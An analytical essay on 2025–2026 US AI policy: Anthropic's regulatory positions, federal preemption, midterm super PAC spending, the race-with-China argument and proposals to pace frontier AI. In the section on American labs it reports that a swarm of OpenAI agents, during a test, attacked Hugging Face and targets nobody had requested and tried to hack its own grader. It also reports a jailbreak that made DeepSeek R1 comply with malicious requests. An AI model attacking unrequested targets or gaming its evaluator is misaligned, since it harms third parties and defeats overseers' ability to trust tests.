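David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought Anthropic had encouraged too much regulation. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means a company shaping its industry's rules to its own advantage. He held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

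Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei replied that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that startups were among its most important customers.

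The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups. SB 53 also gave Anthropic little advantage over its large competitors, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntary safety frameworks. The charge is more plausible against the mandatory testing that Anthropic proposed in 2026, because an established lab can afford it more easily than a new one. But that proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which is a large risk to take just to hinder competitors.

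Amodei also defended the company by listing points on which it agreed with Trump, including support for more energy "in order to win the AI race". That December he met administration officials and senators, and winning the race was again a shared goal, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). That goal had not won the administration over to Anthropic's view of regulation, and one week after the meeting Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

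### Overriding states without Congress

Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override a conflicting state law like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

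Trump has made the China argument to the states. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it included no federal rules in exchange, and the same objection applies to the order.

The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026, and Amodei says Anthropic helped. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it.

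Colorado did retreat from its 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers. EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. This is the best example of federal pressure weakening a state law, but the old law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the lawsuits explain the retreat at least as well as fear of China does.

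### The bargain in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of leading labs, including Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

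In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic had asked for a similar exchange since 2025, with national rules replacing a patchwork of state ones.

By June 2026, Anthropic wanted more than disclosure. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that they were now "clearly here". He proposed mandatory testing by independent experts for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also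 argued for a democratic lead in the same essay, so he, at least, can believe in the contest with China and still want binding rules.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trump remains president, so the bill is not certain to become law.

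Some Republicans also oppose a freeze on state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia treats the speed of AI development as a reason not to forbid new rules for three years, whereas advocates of the race often cite it as a reason not to regulate.

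### Election money

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and those for individual donors to Leading the Future come from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

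| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($12.5 million each in 2025), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife ($25 million) |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Winners among its candidates | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
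| Primary of Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Bores lost, although his supporters spent almost twice as much as his opponents. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First. Leading the Future's high success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the AI groups' largest bet of the general election, and she lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the groups were changing tactics after a backlash from voters in both parties.

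Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favors regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). The donation makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's support for safety rules is only talk. It also confirms part of what Sacks said, because Anthropic is trying to influence who writes the rules, as its opponents are.

### What safety rules cost in months

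In November 2025, Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, tried to calculate how much safety rules would help China. He estimated that the tests in the California and New York bills would cost a large lab about $25 million, while training OpenAI's next major model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for the outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to request next.

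If America can train a model ten times larger than China's best, a 2 percent cost reduces that ratio to about 9.8. The effect in months is based on the earlier estimates that each doubling of the compute ratio adds between 3.25 and 7.2 months to the lead. The table does not account for distillation.

| Policy | Reduction in the American lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2 percent to training costs | 3 to 6 days |
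| Safety rules that add 10 percent | 2 weeks to a month |
| A three-month wait before every release | Up to 3 months |
| Chip sales that cut America's advantage from 10 times to 2 times | 7.5 to 17 months |

The last row uses Alexander's summary of an IFP projection about large chip sales to China. IFP projected the computing power each country would add in 2026, not the total each already had, so the row is only a rough guide. Even so, chip sales on that scale would reduce the US lead by about 80 times as much as the rules Alexander examined. He thinks those rules might even lengthen the lead, because SB 53 requires labs to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft.

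Alexander's argument works well for disclosure and testing but doesn't cover rules that make a lab wait. A delay costs little money but could use up much of a lead that Epoch estimates at seven months. He accepts that much stricter rules could slow American AI substantially, and he expected that question to come up later. It came up within seven months, when Amodei proposed letting the government block releases.

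How much such a power would slow American labs depends on how it works. If every model waits three months for clearance while its developer carries on with the next one, the American lead in released models shrinks by three months only once. Chinese labs that copy American models would also have to wait, which would offset some of the loss. A rule that stopped training would set a lab back further, because it would lose time on every model. If testers finished within a week or two, a safe model would be released with little delay. Opponents of Amodei's proposal can therefore cite China more credibly than opponents of SB 53 could, but they would need to say how long the tests would take.

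Laws on the use of AI may matter more to the race with China than either kind of rule. Alexander worries more about laws like Colorado's original act, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to do yearly assessments of the AI they used. These requirements could discourage adoption, which is where he expects China to compete hardest.

### Whether the rhetoric helps opponents anyway

The AI Now Institute charges that arms-race talk shields companies from regulation. Critics could make a subtler version of this charge against Anthropic. On this view, Anthropic may sincerely support safety laws, but its warnings about China persuade officials that any delay is dangerous, and its opponents then use that belief to argue against the same laws. Anthropic's reputation for safety might make its warnings more persuasive than those of a company that nobody expects to favor regulation.

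Evidence for this could come from opponents quoting Anthropic's warnings in debates on safety bills, or from a legislator explaining that those warnings had changed a vote, but the fights since 2025 have produced no public example of either. Researchers could also show officials or voters Anthropic's statements on China and measure whether their support for safety rules fell, but no such experiment seems to have been published. Sacks, the most prominent opponent, attacked Anthropic's warnings instead of using them.

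Opponents of regulation also may not need Anthropic's help. OpenAI made the China argument against state laws in its own words. CCIA relies mainly on other arguments, such as the difficulty of complying with different rules in different states. It claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, though that estimate depends on its own assumptions about how fast AI spreads. Alexander points out that Sacks opposed safety rules while working to loosen chip controls, which would be a strange choice for someone mainly worried about China's progress. Opponents like these would probably oppose the rules even without the China argument.

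The criticism is more convincing about how strict the rules can become. Even legislators who want regulation now promise to preserve America's lead. A new bipartisan House group says it will curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership, according to Lau and colleagues. The frontier-safety laws that Anthropic helped pass in California, New York and Illinois are about transparency, and Congress has passed no comprehensive law. Race claims could explain this pattern if they blocked rules that cause delay but allowed rules that impose little burden. Legislators may also have simply begun with the easiest step, and Amodei says that transparency and similar measures "felt like all that was possible".

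The new Congress may provide a better test. If members accept audits and incident reports but cite China as their reason for rejecting the power to block a dangerous model, that would be direct evidence that race claims limit safety regulation. To blame Anthropic, a critic would still have to show that its warnings persuaded those members, rather than those of the many other people who say the same thing.

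## Whether a lead over China gives time for safety

Anthropic responds to the worry that race talk discourages caution by arguing that America needs a longer lead. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful safety work, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. By this reasoning, a country that is far ahead can use part of its lead for testing and safeguards and still come first. Anthropic thinks that America may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China about AI safety go best when America has a large advantage.

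This part of the national-security case is the most likely to persuade people who fear AI more than they fear China. Anthropic supports it by pointing to Chinese labs' safety practices. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When American government testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

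These figures show that Chinese labs have been less careful, but not that a close race is the reason. American labs were in the same race, with Chinese competitors only months behind, and behaved differently. Regulation, customers' demands and the size of a lab's safety staff could all explain the difference at least as well.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out the logic of such a buffer in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's caution. It is zero with full caution, 50 percent with half caution, and 100 percent with none.

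The model also uses a number, called enmity, for how much the teams care who wins. When enmity is zero, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and when it is one, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's positions, full caution takes 12 months, the leader is six months ahead, and enmity is at its maximum. If the leader spent eight months on safety, the follower could spend slightly less than two and win. It would take that risk because it prefers a small chance of winning safely to losing. The leader therefore spends only six months on safety, the length of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

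With less enmity, the follower would sometimes rather let a careful leader win than snatch victory with a dangerous system. The leader can then be more careful without being overtaken:

leader's caution = lead ÷ (time needed for full caution × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
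| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

The model supports Anthropic's main claim, since a longer lead allows more care. But halving the enmity between the two sides reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. A policy that lengthens the lead while making the two sides more hostile could therefore leave the danger unchanged or increase it.

The percentages are only illustrations, because nobody knows how long full caution would take or whether any amount of it would be enough. The model also leaves out distillation. A follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does, so a real leader might be able to take more care than its lead suggests. On the other hand, a real company can use its lead to win customers, while teams in the model can use theirs only for safety.

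Jeffrey Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI, he quotes a finding from the same study about teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. In that case, adding teams increases the danger if skill matters little compared with cutting corners, but reduces it if skill matters more. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, which is about the distance between teams rather than their number, but it does show that the results depend on what the teams know.

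Surprisingly, the study found that more information tends to increase the danger, because teams that know exactly where they stand also know how much caution they must give up to win. Real labs have partial information, because their competitors keep unreleased models secret. But a leader that doesn't know it is ahead can't use its lead to take more care. During the missile gap, the United States was ahead but sped up because many of its politicians believed it was behind.

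### American labs racing each other

When more than two teams compete, the leader has to watch the nearest one, whatever its nationality. If the best Chinese lab were seven months behind the leading American lab and another American lab were one month behind, the leader couldn't spend seven months on safety without its American competitor overtaking it. The leader might be willing to lose to that competitor, since an American victory would worry it less than a Chinese one, but its investors and customers might not be.

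The events of 2026 suggest that a national lead does not by itself make AI labs careful. American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones that summer, yet a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A longer lead might have made the labs more careful, but they also had commercial reasons to hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", which would continue even if China had no AI labs.

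Labs may also need much more time for safety than extra computing power can provide. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that three months is far too little. By IFP's figures, doubling American compute would extend the lead over China by at most about three months, although labs could add this to the lead they already have.

Building data centers also changes when the extra time comes, because it brings powerful AI sooner. If Chinese labs keep distilling, doubling American compute would mean that the United States loses about three months of preparation now and gains about a month and a half later, when its models are much more capable.

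Building more computing power could still increase safety if a month of safety work on advanced models achieves more than two months on today's. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But the benefit depends on labs using the time for safety work, which Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure proposals did not require.

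### Talk that brings about a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. When officials hear another country call AI a contest it must win, they have a reason to speed up, neglect safety and share less research, which then confirms the other country's fears. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China was in an all-out race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and warned that American claims of such a race could help create one.

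Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept the premise that advocates use to justify the race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that it makes the race extremely dangerous. A country about to lose would have a strong reason to stop the winner by force. The winner would have to control a system it built in a hurry, and the few people in charge of that system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

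They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears the other will. The race could then end if each side could check what the other was doing, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would also require some penalty for cheating.

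Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. To China, he writes, a very large American lead "could look like a closing window". This is a serious objection to a lead as big as Anthropic wants, but it depends on the advantage being decisive. If AI changes military power gradually, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to want a large lead.

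The argument that talk of a race is self-fulfilling also has a weakness, because it is hard to separate the effect of words from that of policies. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded. American chip controls later gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, regardless of what American officials or AI companies said about a race. But words can also lead to policies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins.

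A government could also keep the export controls but use less adversarial language. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about the controls but doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. In the race model, controls with softer language would lengthen the lead while adding less enmity, though Beijing would still object to the controls.

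### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing models that might be dangerous, used to include a promise to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

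The new rule follows the logic of the race model, in which a leader can be cautious only while it stays ahead. Anthropic can reasonably argue that pausing alone would achieve little if a less careful company took its place. But it gave up the best rebuttal to the charge that companies use competition to avoid scrutiny of their pace when it withdrew its commitment to pause even with a competitor close behind.

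The condition also covers all competitors, not just Chinese ones. If OpenAI is only weeks behind, Anthropic has no significant lead, even if China is two years behind. Three months before Anthropic argued that a national lead would make companies more careful, it adopted a rule under which a national lead alone would not make it pause. The change is weak evidence that fear of China made Anthropic less cautious, because competition between American companies explains it just as well.

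Amodei has since made a different promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a much weaker safeguard because it depends on the company's judgment about the whole technology, while the old one depended on whether a particular model had enough protections.

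### A request to slow down

In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the phrase to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed, in one country or worldwide. On September 12, Amodei joined the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

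He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misbehaving agents might do once they were more capable. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
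2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Under the pacing Amodei described, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He wrote that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress.

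The second step addresses the race between American labs. Amodei thinks the most effective method is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. If every American lab has to wait, none loses ground to another, and the country can use its lead as if it had only one lab. The safety-buffer argument needs such a rule, so it supports regulation more strongly than it supports building data centers.

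The American Conservative objects that such rules would create a cartel, because new companies could not afford to comply. It also questions the independence of the evaluators. METR, a research group that Amodei suggested for the role, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown could help it keep its position. These are good reasons for the government to choose and pay the evaluators, but weaker reasons to reject pacing, since a rule that benefits a company can still be needed.

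### What the essay asks for on China

Amodei still wants to slow China's progress in AI. He asked Washington not to sell it powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also called for action against unauthorized distillation and for democracies to have a lead "as large as possible".

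He also believes, Bauschard explains, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, those projects could overtake them, take the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

That limit is hard to reconcile with the time Amodei wants. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but Epoch AI puts the average American lead at seven months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic asked for in May would provide that time. The slowdown therefore seems to depend on lengthening the lead first, unless China agrees to slow down too.

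The safe delay is also shorter than the lead. If American labs were a year ahead and waited a year while China caught up, they would end up in the close race that the lead was supposed to prevent, just as their models became most dangerous.

The seven-month figure could understate how long America can wait without losing its lead, because it is based on past progress. China might need much longer to reach the present American level if it were short of chips or of new American models to copy. ChinaTalk's work on distillation suggests that this effect could be substantial, but nobody has measured it.

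The essay also weakens the case for hurrying construction. Anthropic wanted permits by 2026 so that the largest training sites could open in 2028. If labs deliberately took an extra year to reach a given level of capability, they would need those sites up to a year later, leaving more time for ordinary permitting. None of the measures against China that NDTV lists involves building more data centers in the United States.

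Someone who favors pacing could still want the data centers, since more American compute lengthens the lead and a longer lead allows more delay. But this would work only if labs used some of the new capacity for safety research, for customers or as a reserve in case China caught up, instead of for developing stronger models. A company with investors to repay would find that difficult unless a law required its competitors to do the same.

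### Beijing's answer

China's government responded within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

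State newspapers made more detailed arguments. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. *China Daily* saw a coordinated attempt to slow China's progress, win favorable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*'s complaint that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". But the newspaper also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and welcomed the planned talks with Washington.

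Some Chinese researchers quoted by the *Global Times* pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. American critics make a similar charge about the data centers. Liu's comment does not show that Anthropic sought that status, and he made it in a newspaper that was campaigning against the essay.

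A less official response came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, whose personal blog post spread widely in September. He writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the models anyway, so he says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates Liu's warning about what society would be like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. Liu wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

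Liu's post shows that someone in a Chinese lab thinks about AI as a race, but it does not show that American statements about China caused this. The race he describes is between companies, and he fears a few firms controlling AI more than he fears the United States. He is also only one engineer, writing about his own career. His distrust of Anthropic still matters, because a DeepSeek employee who expects Anthropic to keep the best AI for a few people is unlikely to accept a permanent Anthropic lead as safe.

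The official statements are limited in a different way, because China's government has an interest in American chips and its newspapers write to persuade. The statements also identify no decision by Beijing to spend more, regulate less or speed up because of what Anthropic said. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's theory predicts such decisions, so the statements support it only weakly. They are better evidence of hostility, which in the race model can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

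Chinese officials also have security fears. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* describes an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the day after Amodei's essay. Chen named Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model as examples of new threats to cybersecurity and claimed that people were using them as weapons. Each country can point to the other's AI as a reason to strengthen its own. However, in July Xi Jinping said AI should always stay under human control, so the two governments share at least one stated concern they could discuss.

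### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected the slowdown, calling the effort to get his administration to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, WYSO reports. In his replies that week, he did not address how long a slowdown would last, what it would achieve or how much of the lead it would use up. His appeal to competition with China shielded the pace of AI development from scrutiny.

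The case is awkward for Anthropic's critics because the company itself asked for the scrutiny, and for Anthropic because Trump rejected its proposal with an argument it had made for two years, that falling behind China would be a disaster. Trump may have had other reasons. TVN24 notes that he is sensitive to the stock market and that shares in AI companies had fallen after the warnings about the technology. There is also no evidence that his worry about China came from Anthropic.

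Trump did not fully adopt the other half of Amodei's plan either. NDTV reports that he kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200s, and that his administration had avoided its harshest options against smuggling and distillation. One reason was China's control of rare earths, which weapons makers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the American AI boom also relies on many data center components from China. A government that wants to build data centers as fast as possible therefore has a reason to avoid harsh measures against Beijing, and that restraint makes the American lead harder to lengthen.

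Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave Amodei's essay general support but did not respond to its demands on China, according to TVN24. Amodei says companies should set voluntary standards while they wait for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The US government has moved slightly in that direction. Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

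### Talks with China

After Trump and Xi met on September 24, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. No limit on either country's AI development is known to have resulted. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the incident channel.

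The hotline agreement is some evidence against Anthropic's claim that talks need a large American lead, since the two governments reached it when the lead was roughly seven months. But a hotline requires little of either government. Negotiating a limit on training would test the claim better, because both would have to give something up.

A limit on training would also expose the conflict between cooperation and chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how Beijing would view cooperation on safety if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Ding expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation, especially if governments come to rely on chips that can report what they are being used for. China might refuse to install American monitoring technology in its data centers, and the United States could learn little from such chips if its controls kept them out of China.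 Ding accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

Amodei proposes pursuing coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims are consistent if the controls give Beijing something to bargain for. The United States could offer chips in return for limits it can verify, but the measures he has proposed keep the chips from China without specifying when it could have them.

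### Whether construction slowed

There is no sign that the call for pacing had slowed data center construction by December 2026. The delays in New York and Texas had local causes. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out in September that companies were still investing heavily in stronger systems while their leaders asked for restraint. Musk's xAI, for example, had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

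This alone does not make the companies hypocritical. Amodei asked for slower improvement in models, not less use of them, and most of the new capacity may go to serving customers. But a company that has committed at least $180 billion to computing power needs large revenues to pay for it, and better models are one of the main ways to earn them. Rules limiting the pace of improvement will therefore be more expensive for a lab to accept if it has built more before they exist.

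In November, Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and limits on the pace of frontier development. He also acknowledged that while a leading company can set a safety standard that others feel they must match, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In December, thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race, and that its safety standards are far too low to justify this. Both were writing about competition between companies, but the same problem applies to countries, since an American lead gives labs time to be careful only if they stop using it to go faster.
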